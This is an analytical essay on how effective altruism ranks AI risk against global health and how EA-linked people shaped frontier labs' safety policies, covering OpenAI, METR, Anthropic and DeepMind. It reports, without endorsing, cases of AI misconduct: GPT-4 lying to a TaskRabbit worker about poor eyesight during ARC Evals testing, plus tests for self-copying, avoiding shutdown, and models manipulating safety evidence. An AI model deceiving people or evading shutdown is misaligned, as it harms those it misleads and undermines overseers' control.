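80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns these criteria into quantities:

- Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem.
- Neglectedness is how little money and labour the problem already receives.
- Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that people could expect to solve by doubling those resources.

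Multiplying the three gives the good that one more dollar would do:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar)

Suppose that ending some disease would add a million years of healthy life, that the world spends $10 million on it, and that doubling that spending would solve a tenth of the problem. An extra $100,000 raises spending by 1%, which solves about 0.1% of the problem and adds 1,000 healthy years. If the world already spent $1 billion on the disease, the same $100,000 would add only 10 years.

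80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale because they differ so much, with two extra points representing a tenfold difference. By its figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on ending factory farming, so factory farming is more than a thousand times as neglected.

In 2016, AI risk scored as over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the true gaps are this large, partly because an extreme score may be a mistake.

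AI's score also depends heavily on how extinction is weighed against other harms. The scoring table treats cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point as equal to ending extreme poverty. 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs its own judgement calls and admits that it does not fully explain them. If this one overvalues reducing extinction risk by a factor of a hundred, AI's score should be four points lower, which is the gap at which 80,000 Hours becomes reasonably confident that one problem ranks above another.

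### Open Philanthropy's case for AI

In May 2016, ten months before the grant to OpenAI, Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why Open Philanthropy was making AI a priority. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%, and expected its effects to rival those of the industrial revolution and to be good on the whole. He did not consider a catastrophic accident very likely, but he thought the stakes were high enough for a small chance to matter.

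Neglectedness was easier to show. Only a few organisations worked on reducing the risks, and most of them were connected to EA. Open Philanthropy knew of only one other private funder on a similar scale, Elon Musk, who was by then busy with OpenAI.

Karnofsky's main doubt had long been whether the problem was tractable, since the technology might be more than a century away. He changed his mind partly because researchers showed him problems they could already study. For example, a system that learns by maximising a reward signal might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward. He also thought that fellowships and similar programmes would be useful even if the early research was not, because more people would come to understand the risks.

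He worried that he was in an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists, so his team asked to talk to 35 AI researchers and spoke to 25 of them. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. But this was weak evidence that the field agreed with him, because a few prominent researchers the team suspected were very sceptical declined to talk.

### One billion dollars, spent two ways

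Whether AI safety ranks above malaria in such a ranking depends on how much the spending is assumed to reduce the risk of human extinction. As an illustration, suppose it costs $5,000 to save a life with bednets, so $1 billion saves 200,000 lives. If the same $1 billion, spent on AI safety, cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive on average. Bednets would then save 25 times as many lives.

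The result changes if future people count too, because extinction would prevent them from living. The two options rank equally at 200 billion present and future lives, and AI safety ranks higher above that. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate far more future lives, with 100 trillion as their most restricted estimate and a trillion trillion as their main one.

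| Lives that count | Expected lives saved by a one-in-a-million cut | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive now) | 8,000 | One twenty-fifth |
| 200 billion | 200,000 | Equal |
| 100 trillion | 100 million | 500 times as many |

Not everyone who cares about future people would accept the last row. Many think we should make sure that whoever lives in the future lives well, but that it is neither good nor bad in itself for more people to exist. Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality, and longtermists reject it, as Crary explains in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023).

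If only people now alive count, $1 billion must cut the risk of catastrophe by one in 40,000 to save as many lives as it would if spent on bednets. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and guess that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. With those minimums, the spending would cut the risk by one in 100,000 and save an expected 80,000 people now alive, fewer than bednets would.

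They call these figures highly conservative, though, and a higher estimate of the danger reverses the result. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and $1 billion still prevents 1% of it, the money saves 8 million present lives in expectation. AI safety saves more present lives than the alternative once the chance of catastrophe exceeds one in 400. Someone who believes that AI is likely to kill everyone soon can therefore put AI safety first without being a longtermist.

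*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, an EA Forum post, made a similar calculation with a 10% risk. It estimated that saving a present life costs $375 through AI safety and $4,500 through bednets. Because the estimates were so uncertain, the post treated these costs as roughly comparable and concluded that strongly preferring AI safety might still depend on valuing future people. A commenter added that the calculation makes AI safety look too cost-effective if the catastrophe comes late in the century, since many people alive today will have died of other causes by then.

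### Small chances of enormous outcomes

Multiplying value by probability can make a very unlikely outcome outweigh all others if it is big enough. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 0.01% chance of humans settling the Milky Way would add at least 10<sup>32</sup> to the expected number of future people, far more than all their Earthbound scenarios combined. Many people would call a donor who neglected malaria for that reason a fanatic. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument may depend on taking very small probabilities at face value.

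They reply that AI safety spending does more good than bednets even if the future includes no space travel or conscious computers. On the restricted estimate of 100 trillion future lives, they calculate that $100 of AI safety spending does as much good as saving 100 lives, while $100 of bednets saves 0.025 lives. They also consider an AI catastrophe more than a remote possibility, citing a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5%.

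One donor still makes only a tiny difference. But a hundred donors giving $1 billion each might together cut the risk by something like one in 1,000, if returns did not diminish. It would be odd if each donor were right to ignore a chance that the group should take seriously.

Greaves and MacAskill's case is weaker on the restricted estimate, where asteroid detection and pandemic prevention both rank below bednets. Of their examples, only AI ranks above bednets, and they say there is no hard quantitative evidence for it.

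### Numbers that evidence cannot check

In an earlier version of their paper, quoted in the critical essay *Against Longtermism*, they simply asked readers to suppose that $1 billion would cut the AI risk by 0.001%. In the 2021 version, they reach the same 0.001% by multiplying two estimates, neither based on a measured result. Their minimum number of future people rose from a quadrillion, the figure quoted in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, to a trillion trillion, a billion times as many, but their conclusion stayed the same. The second essay calls this kind of reasoning irrefutable, and it is hard to think of an observation that would have changed the result.

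Defenders can answer that every donor has to guess. A donor who gives everything to bednets is guessing that money for AI safety would do less good, even if they never write down a number. Some of these guesses can also be checked. Karnofsky forecast a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, which looks cautious at the end of 2026.

The most important guess, how much risk a given sum removes, is also the hardest to check, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented. According to an essay quoted in the EA Forum post, $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million, but the post calls this far from obvious. Even if each one-in-a-million reduction cost $30 million, spending $1 billion this way would be expected to save more people alive today than spending it on bednets. If a single such reduction cost the full $1 billion, as in the illustration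 above, the expected number saved would be far lower than with bednets.

80,000 Hours warns that different assumptions can greatly change its results, and says it weighs other evidence alongside the scores. Peter Singer, whose essay on famine inspired much of the movement, prefers work that is more certain to do good. Crary quotes him as saying that if this is a decisive moment in history, helping people out of poverty and into education may do as much for the future as almost anything else, and if it isn't, "it will have been a good thing to do anyway".

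### Justice and institutions

Alice Crary's objection in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) would stand even if the numbers were better. She argues that the movement prefers simple projects with measurable results to political movements that attack the causes of suffering, and so helps keep unjust institutions going. Of the eight farm-animal charities that the EA group Animal Charity Evaluators recommended for 2019, six mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming.

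Crary does not think new measurements would fix this. In her view, people recognise injustice by engaging with a society and its history, and an observer who adds up wellbeing from a distance will miss it. She therefore thinks it makes no sense to ask which action does the "most good".

Crary's complaint about measurement applies much more to bednets than to AI safety, where there is very little to measure. Her 2023 article challenges the AI ranking more directly. It argues that longtermists rank climate change below AI because they ask whether a threat would end humanity, even though climate change is already killing people, many of them from groups that have long suffered injustice. (Researchers who study AI's present harms have made a similar complaint.) Toby Ord argues that environmental damage is more likely to lead to extinction indirectly, through political instability, and Crary asks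 why that should make it less urgent.

Effective altruists could reply that climate change already gets far more money, so an extra dollar does less good there. This argument is about neglectedness and does not imply that the victims of climate change matter less.

*The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (Berkey, 2017) gives the standard defence against the charge that effective altruism ignores institutions. Berkey argues that the movement's core commitments allow political reform, and that effective altruists should support it wherever the evidence suggests it would do the most good. He argues that because they already fund work on existential risk that has a low chance of success, they should be open to reforms with a low chance of success too. He also asks critics what principle would always put their reforms ahead of both bednets and preventing extinction.

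In its introduction to an interview with Berkey, Knowledge at Wharton compares the effective altruist to a battlefield doctor who treats the wounded instead of just protesting against the war. The comparison is a good defense of bednets, but AI safety work is closer to trying to prevent the war.

*Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* finds longtermists and revolutionaries surprisingly alike. Both hope to make a vastly better future slightly more likely, and both could make things much worse. The reviewer, a philosopher who gives to GiveWell's charities but rejects longtermism, doubts that the evidence determines a single correct probability for either bet, and so thinks both can be reasonable.

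That seems right, and it limits Berkey's defence. Effective altruists may be free to choose political reform, but their reasons for choosing AI instead rest on probabilities that an equally careful person could reject. Crary's alternative has a weakness too, because she gives little help to someone with $1 billion who must still choose between malaria and AI.

### Whether AI risk is still neglected

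In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill could still call AI safety extremely neglected. Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation focused on the field, and it spent less than $30 million a year on it. They described neglectedness as crucial to their argument, and were unsure whether their conclusion would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on protecting the long-term future.

The labs now pay for much safety research themselves. Karnofsky suggested in 2016 that they might pursue every useful line of work and make philanthropy unnecessary. 80,000 Hours' scale takes two points off a problem's score for each tenfold rise in spending on it, which means that an extra dollar does a tenth as much good.

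Coefficient Giving still prefers neglected causes, but its *Strategic Cause Selection* says that a cause need not be neglected if it is important enough, and that importance now counts for significantly more than it did a decade ago. A sceptic might note that this change favours AI, which was easy to call neglected in 2016 and is harder to call neglected now. Coefficient Giving says it learned from experience that very large problems can offer better opportunities even when they are difficult.

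Another answer is that crowding may not always make money less useful. *Effective altruism and systemic change* (Broi, 2019) criticises the movement's assumption that returns diminish because the easiest gains come first. A campaign for a new law, for instance, may achieve nothing until it has enough supporters, and then succeed all at once. If safety work is like that, more money could make the next dollar more useful. The same reasoning would also strengthen the case for the political movements that Crary defends.

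If returns do diminish, the effect on AI safety's ranking depends on whether future lives are counted. A commenter on the EA Forum post, who had written about the question for 80,000 Hours' newsletter, guessed that later donations would do 10 to 100 times less good than the first $1 billion. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, AI safety has a 500-fold lead in the illustration, so it would stay ahead even after a hundredfold drop. For people who count only the living, the post's $375 per life would rise to between $3,750, still slightly cheaper than bednets, and $37,500, far more expensive.

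## From EA priorities to the labs' safety policies

The labs' safety policies cover many of the dangers that effective altruists rank highest. That alone doesn't show that the policies came from the movement, because computer scientists and security officials have worried about the same dangers. The evidence for influence comes in three strengths, from weakest to strongest:

- similar content, where a lab's document names the same risks or remedies as earlier EA writing;
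- shared authors or funders, where people with documented EA ties wrote the document, or EA donors paid for the work behind it;
- a documented decision, where a record shows that the lab adopted something because those people proposed it.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In June 2016 six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They included Paul Christiano and two future co-founders of Anthropic, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah. The paper described five kinds of accident that machine learning might cause, with a cleaning robot as the main example. The robot might break a vase because nobody had told it to avoid side effects, or cover up a mess because it was rewarded for seeing none. It might need more supervision than people had time to give, do something dangerous while experimenting, or use methods learned in one building in another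 where they were unsafe.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" committed no lab to anything. Two of its six writers, Amodei and Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy, but its content only partly resembles EA writing. The paper set aside extreme scenarios such as superintelligence, which the six researchers thought made discussion needlessly speculative, and built on academic research into robustness and safe exploration. Problems of this kind also influenced EA, having helped persuade Karnofsky that AI safety was tractable.

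Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses a much more serious version of the same worry. It includes a threshold for AI systems that could manipulate their successors' training or the evidence people use to judge their safety.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The Charter did not specify who would decide whether a project qualified.

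The fear of a race was familiar in EA circles. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had modelled teams that skimp on safety to finish first. When OpenAI published the Charter, Karnofsky sat on its board and Amodei was one of its senior researchers, and both had EA ties.

Amodei's notes show that he argued for the clause, according to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation that drew on more than 200 pages of them. In 2019, before Microsoft invested, he made keeping the clause his top safety demand. Altman agreed, but Amodei then found that the deal let Microsoft block a merger under the clause. According to the *New Yorker* passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Altman denied that this provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman doesn't remember this. The notes are good evidence of what Amodei wanted,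 but they give only one side of a quarrel between two men who now run competing companies.

Karnofsky objected to the for-profit structure that came with the deal because he thought it undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it, but the minutes record an abstention, which OpenAI says several employees also remember. Either way, he and Amodei could not stop changes they opposed.

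The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but insiders told *The New Yorker* that it no longer guided the company. That April, Altman (2026) set out five new principles in *Our principles* and did not repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing. He expected only that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further. The old clause would have had OpenAI support one leading project, whereas Altman now wanted to share the technology so broadly that nobody holds the "ring of power" (Euronews, 2026). Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company has also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement.

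### Superalignment

OpenAI's superalignment programme addressed the danger that effective altruists working on AI tend to fear most, losing control of systems much smarter than people. OpenAI announced the programme in July 2023, warning of human extinction and promising the work 20% of its computing power. The programme's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years. They planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and then use it to align stronger systems.

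The programme's ties to EA were looser than the Charter's. Leike had once held a research post at the Future of Humanity Institute, but Sutskever has no known EA tie. OpenAI's known motives had more to do with staff. Altman had been talking about endowing a prize, but in the spring of 2023 he began to favour an in-house team. Leike later called the promise of computing power "a pretty effective retention tool". EA may have influenced OpenAI indirectly if many of the researchers OpenAI wanted to keep came from AI safety circles, but there is no record of the company reasoning that way.

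Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told *The New Yorker* that it received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, and a researcher said most of that was on the oldest chips. The researchers believed OpenAI kept better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained, Mira Murati told him the commitment had never been realistic. After Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its wider research arm. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw possible merit in the move but conceded that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

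### ARC Evals and the idea of a threshold

The clearest link between the movement and the labs is Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC). Beth Barnes joined from OpenAI in 2022 to start ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team checked whether the model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Under supervision, GPT-4 hired a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to have poor eyesight. The team concluded that GPT-4 did not yet seem able to spread on its own.

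Open Philanthropy gave ARC $265,000 in March 2022. The FTX Foundation gave $1.25 million, but after FTX went bankrupt, ARC said it would return the money. ARC Evals became a separate non-profit, METR, in December 2023. METR now lists a wider range of donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation as well as funds closer to EA, such as Longview Philanthropy.

The team set out its proposal in September 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that such a policy states which capabilities a lab can handle safely with its current protections, and when it must stop until those protections improve. Suppose a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The lab would have to prevent users from getting that help and thieves from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it could not prevent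 misuse, it would not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would stop developing models with that ability until it could.

Responsible scaling policies meet all three standards of evidence. METR credits Christiano with much of the content and thanks Karnofsky and a colleague, Chris Painter, for help with framing and language. Karnofsky also helped pitch the idea. Anthropic published its policy a week before ARC Evals published its general account, but Anthropic's announcement credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired the policy. Labs might eventually have set thresholds anyway, since the White House had announced in July 2023 that several companies would test their models for self-replication and other dangers. But Anthropic's acknowledgement makes it hard to argue that EA-funded work did not affect how and when the company acted.

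### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the central commitment was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

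Anthropic revised the policy as it tried to follow it. Version 2.0, in October 2024, added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It also downgraded autonomous replication, the danger that ARC Evals had studied most closely, from a trigger for stronger protections to a prompt for further testing. Anthropic no longer thought those protections were necessary at the level of replication it had first considered. Anthropic (2026) lists its lapses in the first year, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Version 2.2, in May 2025, no longer required the next level of security to stop sophisticated insiders.

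Version 3.0 ended the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been arguing for a change for about a year and takes significant responsibility for it. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then without a pause, or something close to one, perhaps for years. He thought less careful labs would carry on if Anthropic paused alone. He also doubted that a pause would alert the world, because Anthropic could no longer prove that its models were safe but had no proof that they were dangerous.

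The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It can still force Anthropic to delay a model able to automate AI research if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk better than Anthropic has. In a close race with careless rivals, Anthropic is free to pause but has not promised to.

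ARC Evals had allowed for something like this in 2023, writing that a lab might continue if rivals posed an unacceptable risk and every other way of stopping them had failed, so long as the lab said openly that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic kept part of that condition. If its case for continuing depends heavily on what rivals are doing, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report making that case, and Anthropic must explain what it did to encourage regulation.

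Karnofsky argues that the old policy did some good without causing a pause. He believes Anthropic would not otherwise have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) aimed at getting help with chemical and biological weapons. This is plausible, since the work needed many teams with other priorities, but he was judging a policy he had helped invent. He says a unilateral pause was never a main aim. But one critic of the change recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as a firm commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

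The rewrite was a documented decision by Karnofsky, who has strong EA ties, and his wish to get the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain" resembles how the movement compares causes. But other people in the same circles thought he had made the policy worse, so the movement's ideas did not dictate the result. Competition probably matters more, since ten months earlier OpenAI had loosened its own rules in case rivals moved first, without anyone of Karnofsky's background in charge.

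Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February 2026. In April it let the trustees request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed access to fully unredacted reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

### The frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI clearly knew of the ARC Evals proposal, because in material for the UK's AI summit in November 2023 it said it called its own version a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" rather than a responsible scaling policy. It published the resulting Preparedness Framework that December. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises it as a system for limiting the development or release of models according to their risk, with a new group of safety advisers. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor with no known EA tie, led the team responsible for the framework,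 which makes it a good example of the idea spreading beyond the people who first proposed it.

At first, OpenAI would not release a model that it rated above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reports that from April 2025 OpenAI would consider releasing a "high" risk model with enough safeguards, and even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI also moved political manipulation from its safety framework to its terms of service.

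Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which announced "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm unless the lab added protections. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the framework, had spent years at GovAI. He had also worked with Christiano and DeepMind colleagues on a 2023 paper about testing models for extreme risks. No public record shows that Google adopted any particular rule because Dafoe proposed it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) credits only a "broader conversation" about such policies.

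The first version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. DeepMind added deceptive models in February 2025, and harmful manipulation and resistance to shutdown that September. Version 3.1, in April 2026, added earlier warning levels and stronger security against theft. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes it as an improvement that still relies on Google's internal judgement, with little external accountability.

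### Which risks come first

| Risk | Anthropic's RSP, July 2026 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Google DeepMind's framework, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked | Covered |
| Cyberattack | No threshold of its own | Tracked | Covered |
| AI-run AI research | Threshold | Tracked | Covered |
| Loss of control | Threshold | Not a tracked category | Covered together with AI research |
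| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Left to terms of service | Covered |

A lab may still have a team working on a risk that its safety policy omits. Anthropic addresses less-than-catastrophic risks through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Its risk thresholds no longer include cyberattacks, but in April 2026 it worked with leading security companies to fix thousands of software flaws that its model Claude Mythos had found.

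The policy format that ARC Evals devised has spread widely among AI companies, but their policies do not follow EA priorities very closely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and the Korean internet company Naver. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks. Six cover AI research run by AI systems, but only three name loss of control or misalignment, the danger that motivated the format and the one most closely associated with effective altruists and rationalists. Anthropic gave misalignment its own threshold a few months later.

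Law now also shapes the list of risks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California and European Union requirements. It has risk tiers for cyberattack, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the EU's code of practice singles out. Manipulation was thus back in OpenAI's formal commitments a year after OpenAI removed it from the Preparedness Framework. GovAI says that the companies' early policies served as a foundation for these laws, so some of what regulators now ask of the labs may have begun with ARC Evals.

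### The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms from existing systems, such as discrimination, surveillance and the poor treatment of workers who label data. Many think talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people AI is already hurting. Of the twelve policies METR compared, only Cohere's and NVIDIA's list unlawful discrimination as a risk.

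*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, makes the broadest case against the labs. Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies descend from twentieth-century eugenics and explain why labs treat building AGI as an obvious goal. They say the labs concentrate power and harm marginalised groups while using the language of safety to avoid accountability.

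An idea's origins are weak evidence about why a lab adopts it now. Modern statistics also owes a great deal to eugenicists, yet researchers in AI ethics rightly use it to measure discrimination. The bundle groups people who disagree, including effective altruists who reject longtermism and give only to global health. It is a better explanation of why some founders wanted AGI than of the details of their policies. DeepMind's founders met their first big investor through a conference on superhuman intelligence, but longtermism cannot explain why OpenAI dropped its promise to help a rival.

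Gebru and Torres's engineering argument is stronger. They point out that engineers test a bridge or a drug against a defined use, which nobody can do for a system meant to do everything, so they argue that labs should build AI for specific tasks instead. The labs' own documents offer some support for this argument. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was finding it harder to rule out with confidence that its models had reached its threshold for AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Google DeepMind described its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and illustrative in its 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz, who fears extinction from AI, similarly complains that OpenAI's rules apply only to dangers it can name and measure in advance. Labs can still test a general model for one dangerous ability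 at a time, as ARC Evals did with GPT-4, but passing those tests doesn't show that the model is safe in general.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how people in the field recruited newcomers and came to treat claims as credible. They studied four areas: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that ideas from EA, longtermism and the study of existential risk are foundational to the field, and that building the community and producing its research reinforce each other. Karnofsky's own worry about an "echo chamber" in 2016 suggests that they identified a real problem.

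Their method is better suited to studying a community than a company. They chose places where people who share these ideas gather, so finding shared ideas was unsurprising. They did not compare those people with safety researchers outside the community, or trace how a particular lab wrote a particular rule. Their study therefore supports claims about similar content and overlapping personnel, but not about how labs made specific decisions.

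In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public concern, but little evidence about how a lab divides its staff and computing power, where one team's gain can be another's loss.

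### Other sources of the same agenda

The fear of losing control of machines is much older than effective altruism. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted. In 1965 I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. Labs now test for essentially this danger under the name of AI research and development. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

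Many academic researchers reached similar conclusions without joining the movement. Hundreds of them, along with Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatures are good evidence of what the academics believed, but the statement owed something to EA funding, because the Center for AI Safety, which organised it, had received money from Open Philanthropy.

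The national security concerns in these policies also come from a mixture of sources. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, and they did not need EA to recognise that cyberattacks are dangerous. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, and most of them have no known connection to EA. But in 2023 METR cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist whose work Open Philanthropy has funded, for evidence that language models could help with biological weapons. Anthropic and DeepMind both measure their security against levels devised by RAND, whose head, Jason Matheny, was briefly one of Anthropic's trustees. Officials would have worried about these weapons anyway, but people with EA funding helped to persuade them that language models were part of the problem.

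The models' abilities now give the labs a reason to act that does not depend on anyone's philosophy. In 2025 OpenAI found that its research tool, before safeguards, was close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anthropic turned on stronger protections that May because it could no longer show that the risk was low, though nine months later it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased Anthropic model scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could replace the company's researchers, up from 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

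Any lab with results like these would have reason to write a safety policy, whatever its staff thought of effective altruism. But labs get such results only if someone tests for dangerous abilities, and ARC Evals was doing that before any of the three labs had a policy requiring it.

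## The argument that people worried about AI should help build it

A lab's safety policy matters only if the lab builds powerful AI, which many people who fear such AI would rather nobody did. Others with the same fear have founded, funded or joined labs, and they usually give some version of this argument:

- Someone will build powerful AI whatever worried people do.
- The labs at the frontier have the most say in how it turns out.
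- A careful lab there can do safety research on the best models, set standards that rivals copy, and tell governments what is coming.
- These gains outweigh the harm the lab does by speeding AI up.

The last claim does not follow from the others. Even if powerful AI is certain to arrive, one more lab may make it arrive sooner and leave less time to make it safe. Suppose a careful lab's research and example cut the chance of a catastrophe by three percentage points. The lab lowers the overall risk if the extra speed adds two points, but raises it if the extra speed adds four. Nobody can measure either effect, so people argue mostly from what the labs have done so far.

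### From Altman's email to Anthropic

Sam Altman made the argument before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. That November he told Musk that the new lab's bylaws would require the board's consent before it released anything that might endanger humanity, according to emails OpenAI published.

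Many effective altruists came to accept the argument, but it did not start with them. Altman had no known EA tie, and DeepMind's founders had reasoned in much the same way five years earlier.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) recalls joining the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up the search for medical treatments, and then asking himself whether he should work on it. He decided that the danger depended on who built AI and how. He wrote this account about twelve years later, as the head of a company whose case for building AI depends on that conclusion.

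At OpenAI, Amodei wanted language models good enough to discuss human values, so that researchers could train them with people's feedback. After GPT-2, he argued that OpenAI should build bigger models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but Amodei won and planned to use ten thousand of Nvidia's best chips at once for GPT-3. This account comes from a book by the journalist Karen Hao.

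Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and has mainly blamed a loss of trust. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer, his OpenAI departure*, he doubted the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders but had no technical disagreement with them. In June 2026, he again gave distrust and a different vision as his reasons, in Business Today's *Why argue with someone when you don't have…* (2026). In NDTV's *Better to follow your own vision*, he advises people to build their own project instead of fighting over someone else's.

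A *Wall Street Journal* account, republished by To Vima, also describes quarrels over power and credit. Amodei had kept OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, off the language-model project, and was angry at being left out of plans for a meeting with Barack Obama. When Altman came to his house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks he wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public good" companies, which do safety research and deal with AI's dangers. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. He, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues then left.

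The founders were in a hurry. Several of them had shown in research on "scaling laws" that models improved predictably with more data, more computing power and greater size, so the price of competing would keep going up. One of those who left told Hao, "We're on a clock". So although the founders talked about safety, they expected from the start to train very large models.

Anthropic published its reasons in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). It expected some of the worst problems to appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods to work only on large models. It also thought that if future models were very dangerous, only someone with large models could prove it. Anthropic accepted that this created a difficult trade-off, since research meant to make AI safe might speed up the release of dangerous technology. It said that if the evidence showed nobody could make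 advanced AI safe, it would "sound the alarm" and help the world's institutions stop its development.

### Did worried people start the race?

Remmelt Ellen, a critic from within the AI safety community, thinks this trade-off went badly wrong before Anthropic existed. In *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025), Ellen argues that Amodei's circle did as much as anyone to start the race it feared. An improved GPT-2 helped overcome Bill Gates's doubts about Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in OpenAI. The scaling laws paper of January 2020, which several of Anthropic's future founders co-wrote, showed competitors what to do. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into language models.

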